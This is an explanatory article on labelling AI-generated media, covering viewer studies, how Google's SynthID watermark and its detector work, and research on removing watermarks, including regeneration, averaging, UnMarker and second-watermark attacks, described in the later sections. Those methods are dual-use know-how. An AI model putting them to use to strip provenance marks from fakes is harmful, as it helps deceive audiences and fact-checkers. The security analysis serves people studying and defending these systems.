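*Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, a Czech article by Vít from September 2026, describes how "Made with AI" or "AI info" can still appear on real pictures taken with a camera. Such errors are likely to become more frequent as platforms add detectors that estimate from the pixels whether AI was used. YouTube has a sensible compromise, letting creators remove a label applied by its internal detector but not one based on more reliable evidence.

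Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that Instagram announced on 2 December that it would stop recommending the posts of users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos. Instagram admitted that its systems "may not always get this right" and will let creators ask for a review. Mistakes are now more serious than in 2024, when a wrong label was an insult to the photographer. A photographer whose real picture Instagram mistakes for undeclared AI could lose most of their audience, at least until someone reviews the appeal.

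### What viewers do with a label

All this effort is useful only if labels change what people believe. Several large experiments suggest that they do, modestly, but that they also change beliefs they were not meant to affect.

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked each of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU whether they believed the claims in 24 imitation social media posts. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and each half contained six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For a third group, the researchers deliberately misplaced a third of the labels, so that some AI images had no label and some real photographs had one.

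In the experiment, people correctly judged false claims that came with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't, a gain of 2.8 percentage points. But they had been told to look for false claims, so they were probably more alert than people normally are on social media, which left less room for a label to help.

The same people became less willing to believe true claims with labelled AI images. They also became more willing to believe false claims that came with real photographs. To measure the overall effect, the researchers used a standard index of how well someone can tell true from false:

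d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, FA is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so participants were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when labels were present. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Participants seem to have taken "AI-generated" to mean roughly "false", and to have assumed that the platform had approved any photograph without the label.

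Labels meant to describe how an image was made can also make people doubt the story it accompanies. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 participants in which labels lowered people's belief in political news posts with AI images, and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Suspicion that an image is AI-generated can have a similar effect without a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. Those who thought it was synthetic rated the outlet lower.

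The evidence on whether labels reduce sharing is mixed. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 with 7,579 Americans, each of whom saw one misleading post with an AI image. Labels of various kinds reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. But a plain "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post. The wordings that did reduce sharing in the first experiment, such as "Manipulated" and "False", indicated a problem with the content. Both this work and the larger study of political posts measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

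In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) describe three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. The fake confession still influenced viewers who had been warned beforehand that the video was a deepfake.

In most of the audits, the majority of fakes had no label. If viewers expect platforms to label AI, an unlabelled fake might look more genuine than it would if platforms labelled nothing. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users in *Implied Authenticity Effect*. Each user saw twelve posts, six with AI images. In the groups that saw labels, the researchers labelled only three of the six AI images, chosen at random.

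An "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on other images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. Real photographs seem to account for most of that increase, which is a benefit. For unlabelled AI images, the estimated increase was about half as large and not statistically significant, and the researchers say their sample was too small to be conclusive.

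Höltervennhoff and colleagues also conclude that people who see labels are more likely to fall for unlabelled AI fakes, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The group shown misplaced labels judged AI fakes less accurately than the group shown correct ones. That would happen even if unlabelled fakes gained no credibility and only lacked a warning. The study of political posts supports the general effect, since it found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

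A rough calculation shows how much coverage matters if the effect on fakes is real. On the German study's scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered a fake's perceived authenticity by 0.091, and the uncertain estimate for a bare fake is a rise of 0.011. If platforms label a share *s* of fakes, the average change is

−0.091*s* + 0.011(1 − *s*)

which is zero when *s* is about 11%. At the 33% that the Maastricht and St Gallen researchers found for deepfakes in news and politics, labels would still lower the average fake's credibility by about 0.02. Below 11% they would raise it. Deceivers who choose unmarked generators and scrub their files could well get under that line, and their fakes would then gain a little credibility from the labels on everyone else's.

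## SynthID, Google's watermark for AI images

In the September 2026 upload test, the marks that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers detect lasted better than any others the generators had put on the files. Both companies use SynthID, which Google DeepMind introduced in August 2023. Google hasn't released the software to the public, but *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the image version works and which attacks it was designed to resist.

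### How the signal gets into the picture

SynthID uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns one that looks the same but has slightly different pixels. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score, which is high if the picture seems to contain the watermark. Nobody draws the hidden pattern by hand. The networks arrive at it during training, which repeats four steps many times:

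1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. The training software applies a random edit, such as a crop, a small rotation or some compression, to both the marked picture and an unmarked one.
3. The decoder classifies each of them as marked or unmarked.
4. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors.

With no other constraint, the encoder could solve this problem by covering the picture in thick stripes. Training therefore also limits how much the picture may change:

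minimise the average of L(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + L(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random edit. L is the penalty for a wrong answer, d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference the designers will accept. A larger ε lets the watermark survive heavier editing but makes it easier to see.

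The random edits during training make the watermark durable. A signal confined to one corner would fail if that corner were cropped out, so training pushes the networks towards patterns that don't depend on any one part of the picture. Gowal and colleagues listed 30 edits that anyone can make on a phone or that software makes automatically. They found that designers of earlier watermarks had often overlooked simple ones, such as flips and small rotations.

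Google adds the watermark after the model has generated the image, whereas Stable Signature's generator produces images that are already watermarked. One detector can therefore cover all of Google's image models, including future ones. Users could easily delete a separate watermarking step from an open-weight model, but Gemini's images all come from Google's servers, where users can't remove that step.

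Automatic measures of image quality missed obvious flaws, so the team relied on people to judge whether the watermark was visible. Team members looked at original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The goal was to make the watermark faint enough that they would be right no more than about 60% of the time. Outside raters saw one picture at a time and looked for flaws. The watermark was hardest to hide in logos, pixel art and nearly uniform pictures, because they have little texture. Google can choose to leave such pictures unmarked.

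The watermark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that tells different generators or customers apart. SynthID-O, the version Google supplies to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512×512-pixel image. The payload is more fragile than the watermark as a whole because one wrong bit corrupts it. If each of the 136 bits had an independent 99% chance of surviving an edit, all of them would survive only about 25% of the time. SynthID therefore has a separate score for whether a watermark is present, and can detect one whose payload is no longer readable.

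### Where to set the threshold

Someone has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. The trade-off is easiest to see in a simpler kind of watermark, in which the encoder hides a known string of k bits and the detector counts how many of them it can read back. An unmarked picture contains no message, so the detector gets what are in effect k coin flips, each with a 50% chance of matching. The chance of at least t matches is

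P = Σ C(k, i) / 2^k, for i from t to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match. With 48 bits and a threshold of 41 matches, 87,825,941 of the roughly 281 trillion possible strings would pass. That is about 3 in 10 million, or roughly 310 false alarms per billion unmarked pictures.

Editing damages real watermarks too. Suppose a harsh edit leaves each hidden bit with only an 80% chance of being read correctly. The average damaged picture then has about 38 matches, so a detector that requires 41 will miss most of them. A lower threshold finds more:

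| Matches required, out of 48 | Damaged watermarks detected | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 2.5% | About 1 |
| 41 | 23% | 310 |
| 38 | 64% | 31,000 |
| 36 | 85% | 360,000 |

Lowering the detection threshold from 41 to 36 detects nearly four times as many damaged watermarks but produces more than a thousand times as many false alarms.

These figures depend on the coin-flip assumption, which Gowal and colleagues reject for real watermarks. A decoder might tend to read certain bits as 1 whenever a picture contains a lot of sky, for example, and unmarked pictures would then pass more often than the formula predicts. SynthID instead compares each picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked:

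p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If none of 999 unmarked pictures scores as high as the one being checked, p is 0.001. If the detector reports a watermark only when p is at or below a chosen threshold, its false positive rate is at most that threshold, with no assumption about coin flips. To guarantee a rate of 3 in 10 million, Google would need more than three million unmarked pictures, and they would have to resemble the ones people submit. Google can make the same comparison with marked pictures, so the detector can give no verdict when a score fits neither group well.

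Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). Even tiny error rates matter at that volume. If a million unmarked files went through in a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms, while the rate in the 41-of-48 example would produce about one every three days. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no accuracy figures in the documents for Google's public detector, so outsiders can't tell what its false positive rate is.

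### How well it survives editing

The best published figures are for SynthID-O. Google's researchers applied their 30 edits to 10,000 photographs, both at random strengths and at the most severe setting they considered reasonable. They set every watermark's threshold to give 0.1% false positives on average under the severe edits, then counted how many marked pictures each detector found. The second column of figures shows the best result that any of seven rival watermarks achieved on each kind of edit:

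| Edits at the most severe setting | SynthID-O | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% |
| Spatial, such as rotation | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined | 98.06% | 55.96% |

SynthID's advantage is mostly in spatial and combined edits. These are common on social media, where people crop a picture, add a filter and let the platform compress it. Adobe's TrustMark, which C2PA software can use to recover lost manifests, detected only about a quarter of its watermarks after severe spatial edits. StegaStamp, an academic system from 2020, did as well as SynthID against noise but left the most visible flaws in its pictures.

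However, Google was testing its own product on edits that it had chosen and had built the system to withstand. The rival watermarks came from teams with other priorities. SynthID-O may also differ from the version in Gemini. The Reuters test of Meta's Content Seal showed that a company's own durability claims need some outside support.

Ars Technica's article *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) also says that the watermark doesn't solve AI misinformation. A French article with the same headline, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to editing and compression, but says poor compatibility between platforms limits its usefulness.

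Google acknowledges that enough editing can defeat SynthID. Rijo reports that Google's FAQ for the detector lists heavy modification as one reason it may find no watermark in an AI-made file, and that Google asks users to upload the highest-quality copy they can find. That is difficult for someone checking a viral picture, who may have only a version that has been copied repeatedly.

### What an attacker would need

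Besides accidental damage from ordinary edits, Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who want to remove a watermark, forge one on a picture that Google's tools never processed, change the payload, or steal the networks and their secret keys. The danger depends mainly on what an attacker has access to. An attacker with a copy of the decoder can calculate which small changes will fool it, and one with the same picture before and after marking can examine the difference. Someone who has neither must work without feedback, unless they can send pictures to a detector and see the results.

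The researchers write that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive on a large scale, which would stop a business that wants to remove watermarks from millions of pictures. This offers less protection against one person with a single picture and plenty of time, and research attacks such as UnMarker show that people are seriously working on removal. To defend against forgery, SynthID makes each watermark depend on its picture, so a watermark copied to another picture should not work.

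In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and shown how to strip the watermark from AI images or insert it into other pictures. Google said the claim was untrue. Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* answers, "Kind of, but not really."

The developer had started from AI-generated images that were meant to be pure black. Such images have no content, so any pixel that isn't black could come from the watermark. This approach is sensible, and it resembles the weakness that Google's researchers had described in nearly uniform pictures. But if the watermark depends on the picture, the pattern in a black square may reveal little about the one in a photograph. The developer also admitted that they could not remove SynthID completely, according to AIChief, a site that covers AI tools.

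That admission doesn't settle whether the method works, because an attacker only has to bring a watermark's score below the detection threshold, not remove every trace of it. In the 48-bit example, a picture with 38 matching bits still contains most of its watermark, but a detector that requires 41 matches won't flag it. AI Productivity, another site on AI tools, noted that Google denied the claim without explaining in detail where the developer's method went wrong. No independent laboratory seems to have tested the claim since, and it remains unclear how often the method gets a picture past Google's detector.

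If an outsider finds a reliable attack, Google can retrain the decoder and deploy it immediately. A flaw in the encoder is much harder to fix, because images already in circulation will keep their old watermarks. Google must continue to detect every version it has used, and each old version still has its weaknesses.

### Who should have a detector

A watermark is of little use to the public if only Google can read it. In July 2026, an AI-generated picture of US Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely on social media. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at Snopes exposed the picture by finding a SynthID watermark in it. The watermark had survived sharing, and the fact-checkers had a tool that could read it.

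The same tool would help someone make a better fake, because they could keep editing the picture and checking it until the watermark was no longer detected. In Google's severe test, combined edits hid the watermark in 1.94% of photographs. If each new combination of edits independently had that chance of working, someone who tried 35 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Failures probably cluster on certain pictures, so the number of attempts needed could be far higher or lower. Without a detector, the same person wouldn't know whether any of the 35 edits had hidden the watermark. An attacker could also use the detector's results to train an imitation of it, then study the imitation in private.

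Google has dealt with this by widening access in stages. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a web portal in May 2025, which Google at first opened only to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers. Google then let everyone check images in the Gemini app, and by May 2026 people had used the app's checks 50 million times. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced that the portal was open to all.

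The portal has several protections against systematic testing. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google limits how many files they can check each day. Its terms ban bulk checking by software. Google deletes uploads after giving the result but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours, which could help it notice people who repeatedly upload one picture with small changes. For images, the portal reports only whether it detected a watermark. A numerical score would be more informative to fact-checkers, but attackers could also use it to see whether each edit brought them closer to changing the result.

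These limits should hinder large-scale scrubbing much more than they hinder someone carefully preparing one important fake, who may need only a few dozen checks. They also exclude some honest users. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, complains that people without an account at one of the three companies can't use the portal, and Google confirmed that it offers no other way in. AI companies are also becoming less able to keep detectors private, since they are now expected to provide them under European law.

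### Scale and partners

By October 2026, Google had put SynthID on more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio. In May the figures had been 100 billion and 60,000 years, which implies that Google marked roughly half a billion images and videos a day over the summer. People were making about a million checks a day, or one for every 500 or so files Google marked. Gowal and colleagues expected automated systems to do most of the checking eventually, as social networks and search engines scan what passes through them. The platforms' willingness to look for the watermark would then matter more than any public website.

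The portal also gives the public a common detector for several companies' marks, which people didn't have in the summer. It recognises files from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google says support for Apple will come soon. TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026) describes Apple's plan to use the watermark on iPhones. Sood's *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, adopted SynthID for its audio in June, but the portal doesn't cover ElevenLabs.

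With more partners, the portal can return a positive result for more files, but a negative result still means little. The portal's page warns that it "is not a general AI detector". Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such tools may do harm by creating false confidence in content marked as genuine. SynthID never marks anything as genuine, but someone who uploads a picture and reads "Watermark not detected" could easily think the picture is genuine.

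### Wrong answers

Some of the worst errors so far have come from Gemini, the chatbot that delivered the results. In January 2026, the White House posted a doctored photograph in which a woman named Levy Armstrong appeared to be crying. When The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about the picture three times, it first said the picture contained signs of manipulation with Google's AI, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it. The White House didn't dispute that the picture was doctored.

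Six months later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a fault that it could reliably reproduce. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes uploading a real picture and an AI-generated one to the same Gemini chat and asking about each in turn. Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second, whichever came first. It made the same mistake with videos. The watermark may have been working correctly, and Gemini may have passed on the wrong result. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and the site's tests seemed to confirm this.

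The standalone portal doesn't involve the chatbot, but some of its results are still disputed. On 21 October, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that politicians had shared five images that Google's SynthID detector flagged as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Five pictures are too few to establish an error rate, and the politicians could have been wrong about some of them. A staff member may have tidied up a photograph with an AI tool without mentioning it, which could be enough to add the watermark. But Google's decision to change the detector suggests that the detector was at least partly at fault. Disputes over retouched photographs will probably become more common once Apple's editing tools also add the watermark, because many more real pictures will then test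 positive due to edits their owners have forgotten or never knew about.

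## Experiments and proofs on removing watermarks

Google tested SynthID mostly against ordinary edits, but someone trying to remove a watermark can do much more than crop or compress a picture. Researchers have published many successful removal attacks, and the reason they succeed matters for labelling laws. If the attacks exploit flaws in particular designs, better engineering could fix those flaws, but if every watermark has the same weakness, no law can make watermarks impossible to remove.

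### Adding noise and rebuilding the picture

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2023) describes and analyses regeneration, the best-understood attack. The attacker adds enough random noise to a marked picture to mask the watermark, then uses an image generator to remove the noise. Diffusion models do this well because they make pictures by removing noise. The model rebuilds sky, brick and skin from what it learned in training, but mostly doesn't restore the watermark. The attacker needs no detector and no knowledge of the watermark.

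Zhao and colleagues also proved a minimum for how well this works. The attacker first turns the picture into a representation, a list of numbers that stands for it. The list can simply be the pixel values, or it can be the compressed version that a diffusion model uses internally. Suppose the watermark shifts this list by a distance of at most D, and the attacker adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of size s to each number. For any detector with a false positive rate of a,

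share of marked pictures missed ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − D/s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula comes from the fact that, once the noise is added, telling a marked picture from the same picture without the mark is as hard as deciding whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on D/s. When the curves overlap heavily, no test can do this reliably. The generator can't make the mark easier to detect afterwards, because it works only from the noisy version.

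When D/s = 1 and a = 1%, every possible detector misses at least 91% of the marked pictures, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − 1) ≈ Φ(2.33 − 1) ≈ 0.91. A detector that flagged 1% of pictures at random would miss 99%, so very little of the watermark is left.

| D/s | Minimum missed, with 1% false positives | Minimum missed, with one false positive in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 63% | 99.7% |
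| 3 | 25% | 96% |
| 4 | 5% | 77% |

The last column is the more relevant one for a busy public detector, whose need to avoid false alarms makes the attacker's job easier.

The proof covers detectors not yet invented, even one that has exact copies of the picture with and without its watermark. But the noise it requires can be very large. A colour picture of 512×512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. If a faint watermark changes each value by about 1% of the brightness range, and the representation is the pixels themselves, then D = 0.01 × √786,432, or about 8.9. To reach D/s = 1, the attacker would need noise almost nine times as large as the brightness range, which would destroy the picture.

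Attackers need far less noise in practice than the proof requires. A compressed representation tends to shrink the watermark more than the picture, which lowers D. Real detectors also don't have the clean original for comparison, so they fail at lower noise levels. Zhao and colleagues put four published watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 AI images and set the detectors to allow about 1% false positives. Regeneration removed at least 98% of the marks for three of the four, including two that Stable Diffusion has used. The pictures stayed close to the originals, though some versions of the attack blurred them.

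### Watermarks that change the whole picture

The fourth watermark, StegaStamp, survived every attack except a diffusion model with a lot of noise. The quality scores that Zhao and colleagues report, converted to average pixel error, imply that it also changes pictures about four times as much as the others do. If D grows in the same proportion and the attacker keeps the noise constant, the guaranteed share of misses falls from 91% to 5% (the top and bottom rows of the table). The attacker can restore the guarantee with four times as much noise, but then the generator has to invent more of the picture.

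Tree-Ring, a watermark from 2023, takes this much further. It hides a pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise, so the watermark influences what the picture shows. The same request with and without the watermark can produce two different dogs on two different bicycles. D is then roughly the distance between two different pictures, and noise strong enough to hide it would also erase the composition. The formula still holds, but an attacker who adds that much noise would end up with a different picture.

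Researchers call watermarks like Tree-Ring semantic because they can alter a picture's content. Tree-Ring resisted regeneration, and Zhao and colleagues urged the industry to move towards semantic designs. But these designs have drawbacks. StegaStamp leaves visible blurring, and a company can use Tree-Ring only on pictures it generates itself, not on a finished photograph that somebody retouches with AI.

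Tree-Ring also has a weakness unrelated to D. In 2024, Yang, Ci and colleagues showed in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* that its pattern leaves much the same faint ripple in every picture. Averaging many marked pictures blurs their contents together but preserves the ripple. Subtracting the ripple cut the share of Tree-Ring pictures that a detector found, at a 1% false-positive rate, from 100% to between 8% and 14%.

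Averaging also defeated several other watermarks with a fixed pattern, but detectors still read more than 95% of the hidden bits in watermarks that adapt to each picture, such as Stable Signature. SynthID should also resist averaging, since Google makes each mark depend on its picture. Vulnerability to averaging is therefore a design flaw that engineers can fix. A defender could reasonably hope for a watermark that makes large changes, adapts to the picture and resists both attacks.

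### An argument against all strong watermarks

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has a way to judge the output's quality and a way to make small random changes that often preserve it. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without significantly lowering the output's quality. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as crops and compression.

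The attack starts from the premise that a forger rarely needs one particular picture. Someone faking a flood, for example, could use many different convincing pictures of a flooded town. The attacker makes a small random change to the marked picture, uses the judge to check whether the result is at least as good, keeps the change if it is, and otherwise discards it. After many rounds, the picture is very different from the original but no worse.

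A watermark detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of all possible good pictures, because otherwise it would often flag unmarked ones. If an attacker keeps altering a marked picture while preserving its quality, and the changes range widely enough over the good pictures, the result will almost certainly be one that the detector doesn't flag. The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or know which watermarking method was used, and can use much weaker models than the one that made the picture.

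A generator can only watermark its output if it has several good answers to choose from, and an attacker relies on the same range of answers to remove the mark. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a user adds arbitrary conditions to a request until only one good answer remains. A model capable enough to find that answer could not watermark it. For this reason, they expect better models to favour the attacker.

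For images, the assumption that an attacker can judge quality is the easier of the two to accept, because checking a picture takes less skill than making it, and models that can describe and rate pictures have improved a great deal since 2023. Still, Google's SynthID team found that automatic quality measures missed flaws that people noticed at once. Such misses matter more in this attack than in ordinary use, because the attacker keeps every change that passes the quality check, so a flaw the check misses may grow with each round. A person can inspect the final picture but can hardly inspect every step.

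The assumption about random changes has two parts. The first is that small changes often preserve quality, which is plausible because an open model can repaint a patch of wall without spoiling the scene. The second is that these changes can reach a wide range of good pictures in a reasonable number of steps, which is much harder to check. In the flood picture, repainting patches might replace every brick but leave the church tower where it was, because moving it would require intermediate versions with half a tower, which the judge would reject. A watermark that influenced the composition could then survive longer than the attacker is willing to wait.

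Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on two image watermarks, Stable Signature and one from an open-source library, and removed both with minor loss of quality. They didn't test it on semantic watermarks, for which the second assumption is most doubtful. The theorem shows that nobody should expect watermarks in general to be unremovable, but not that removing a given one is quick or cheap. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks have uses, such as keeping AI output out of training data and making misinformation more expensive to produce.

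### UnMarker

In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner, from Waterloo in Canada, present a practical attack on semantic watermarks. They conclude by elimination that a watermark would be in the strengths of a picture's frequencies, which describe how much of the picture consists of gradual changes in brightness, as in a clear sky, and how much of rapid ones, as in hair. A detector must look for the same features in every picture. Individual pixels, for example, are a poor choice because their values depend on the subject and a crop can remove them. Frequency strengths follow a similar pattern in most pictures, so a small shift in them can serve as a signal.

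UnMarker disturbs that pattern without reading the watermark. Kassis compares this to damaging the address on a letter so it can't be delivered. The software crops the picture slightly, then distorts the rapid and gradual changes as much as it can while a model of human vision still rates the result as similar to the original. Ordinary invisible watermarks mostly use the rapid changes, where a small disturbance is enough to disrupt them. Because semantic watermarks mostly use the gradual changes, UnMarker also has to alter groups of neighbouring pixels together.

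The first version of the paper, *UnMarker* (2024), reports tests on 100 pictures for each of seven watermarks. The researchers also ran regeneration with a diffusion model and the same crop:

| Watermark | Type | Still detected after UnMarker | Still detected after regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Yu2 | Ordinary | 0% | 3% |
| Stable Signature | Ordinary | 4% | 0% |
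| PTW | Ordinary | 11% | 16% |
| Yu1 | Ordinary | 31% | 8% |
| Tree-Ring | Semantic | 40% | 79% |
| StegaStamp | Semantic | 43% | 95% |

UnMarker's advantage is almost entirely in the last two rows. Against ordinary watermarks, regeneration did about as well, though it changed the pictures more. Yu2 is an exception to the theory, since it doesn't depend on frequencies and the crop alone defeated it. The claim in the paper's title that the attack is "universal" therefore rests on an argument by elimination and a handful of tests, not a proof.

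Kassis and Hengartner are too harsh in considering a watermark useless once its detector finds less than half of the attacked pictures. They reason that a coin toss would find half, but a coin toss would also flag half of all real photographs, while they set most of these detectors to flag fewer than 1% of unmarked pictures. Suppose a fact-checker tests 100 real photographs and 100 fakes whose StegaStamp watermarks have been attacked. The detector should correctly flag 43 of the fakes and wrongly flag about one photograph, so a positive result remains strong evidence that a picture is fake. A negative result has lost most of its value, because 57 of the 156 unflagged pictures, or 37%, are fake.

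The only figure for SynthID comes from Kassis, who told The Register that UnMarker reduced detection from 100% to around 21%, according to United Nations University. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* makes the weaker claim that the method worked more than half the time on different AI models, including SynthID. A fall to 21% would be much worse than any result in Google's own tests, where severe combinations of ordinary edits left 98% of watermarks detectable. These results don't conflict, because Google was measuring accidental damage rather than deliberate removal. Google may also have changed SynthID since Kassis tested it.

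In April 2026, Google denied that a developer had reverse-engineered SynthID, but the denial concerned a different tool and is not evidence about UnMarker. A useful reply would be to publish the current SynthID's detection rate on pictures that UnMarker has processed.

Researchers also dispute the quality of UnMarker's pictures. On a scale of perceived difference from 0 to 1, its average scores were between 0.05 and 0.15, and Kassis and Hengartner treat anything up to 0.15 as visually similar. *SPFM-Net* (2026), which presents a rival attack, reports a score of 18.23 decibels for UnMarker on one watermark and 42.76 for its own method, equivalent to average pixel errors of about 12% and 0.7% of the brightness range. Some of that gap may come from UnMarker's crop, since a pixel-by-pixel comparison penalises a picture that has merely shifted, and Kassis and Hengartner reject such measures as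 misleading. SPFM-Net's method alters the picture less, but it also did less damage to one of the watermarks, corrupting 12% of the hidden bits compared with UnMarker's 37%.

Kassis says UnMarker needs at most two minutes per picture on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with 40 GB of memory. *DeMark* (2026), another rival, puts UnMarker's time at up to five minutes. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, those times work out to about 7 and 17 cents per picture, which is trivial for someone with a single fake. For a business with a million pictures, even the two-minute figure would mean about $67,000 and 33,000 hours of computing time. Google hopes to deter large-scale removal with this kind of obstacle.

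### Attacks and defences since 2024

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a watermark-removal contest in 2024 called "Erasing the Invisible". Contestants knew which watermarking method they faced in only one of the two tracks. The winning team, Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible effect on the pictures. The contest showed that skilled teams could combine known techniques to remove the academic watermarks of the time, even without being told which method had been used. Its results are now two years old and provide little evidence about the watermarks that companies have introduced since.

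Later attacks address the main weakness of regeneration, which is that adding more noise destroys more of the picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes CtrlRegen, which starts from pure noise that contains no trace of the watermark. It then uses information about the original's content and layout to guide the generator to a similar picture. A watermark could still survive if that information contained part of it, so a mark in the composition is more likely to survive than one in the fine detail.

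Other methods are designed to remove watermarks with fewer resources or less damage to the picture. DeMark suppresses the watermark by compressing the picture's internal representation, and needs neither a detector nor a ready-made image generator. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) also assumes an attacker who has only the marked picture. It separates out the picture's structure and filters the parts where a watermark is likely to be.

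*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a second watermark suppressed the first in all eight methods tested, and damaged the pictures far less than diffusion-based removal did. Watermarking software is trained to make changes that people can't see but detectors can reliably pick up, and an attacker needs much the same kind of change. The attack also works on pictures of unknown origin, because a small classifier could usually identify the method that had marked a picture. The second watermark carries its own message, so the attacker can also use it to make a false claim about where the picture came from.

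One watermark could also weaken another by accident, for example if someone generates a picture with one company's tool and retouches it with another's. That wouldn't matter much if both watermarks identified the picture as AI-generated, but it would matter to a company trying to trace its own output. As more companies add watermarks, they will need to test how well their marks coexist.

*SpreadMark* (2026) applies a defensive technique from radio, spreading each bit of the message over the whole picture as a secret pseudo-random pattern. A detector that knows the pattern adds up thousands of tiny contributions. Suppose each contribution is only 1% as strong as the noise around it. In a 512×512 picture, the total signal grows with the number of pixels, 262,144, but random noise grows only with the square root of that number, 512, so the total signal is about five times as strong as the total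 noise.

Spreading the watermark doesn't escape the regeneration bound, because the bound depends on the total size of the change, not on how the designer distributes it. Spreading can help a real detector get closer to the best performance the bound allows, but it also depends on keeping the patterns secret. SpreadMark assumes that the patterns never leak or change, so a leak would expose every picture that already carried the watermark.

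*Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) combines semantic and non-semantic watermarks to counter UnMarker. The idea is sensible, since an attack tuned for one type may leave enough of the other to detect. But UnMarker already disturbs both the gradual and the rapid changes in a picture, so a second mark helps only if removing both damages the picture noticeably more than removing one. Any test should also let the attacker adapt to the new design, because many watermarks have looked strong when tested against earlier attacks.

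Audio watermarks are harder to hide than image watermarks, because a voice recording contains fewer values than a picture and listeners notice faint hiss. People also often compress, re-record and change the speed of audio. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of attack and found none that withstood them all. The tests included ordinary distortions as well as deliberate attacks, so a voice clip could lose its watermark by accident.

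A detector has more chances to find a watermark in video, because a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 images. Even if an attack hid the watermark in most frames, the detector could combine the faint evidence from all of them. The attacker also has to alter neighbouring frames consistently or the video will flicker. Running UnMarker separately on each frame at two minutes apiece would take eight hours, or $16 at the same assumed price. Video-specific attacks can be faster, and heavy compression weakens the watermark at no cost. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) tested four video watermarks against removal and forgery and still found significant vulnerabilities.

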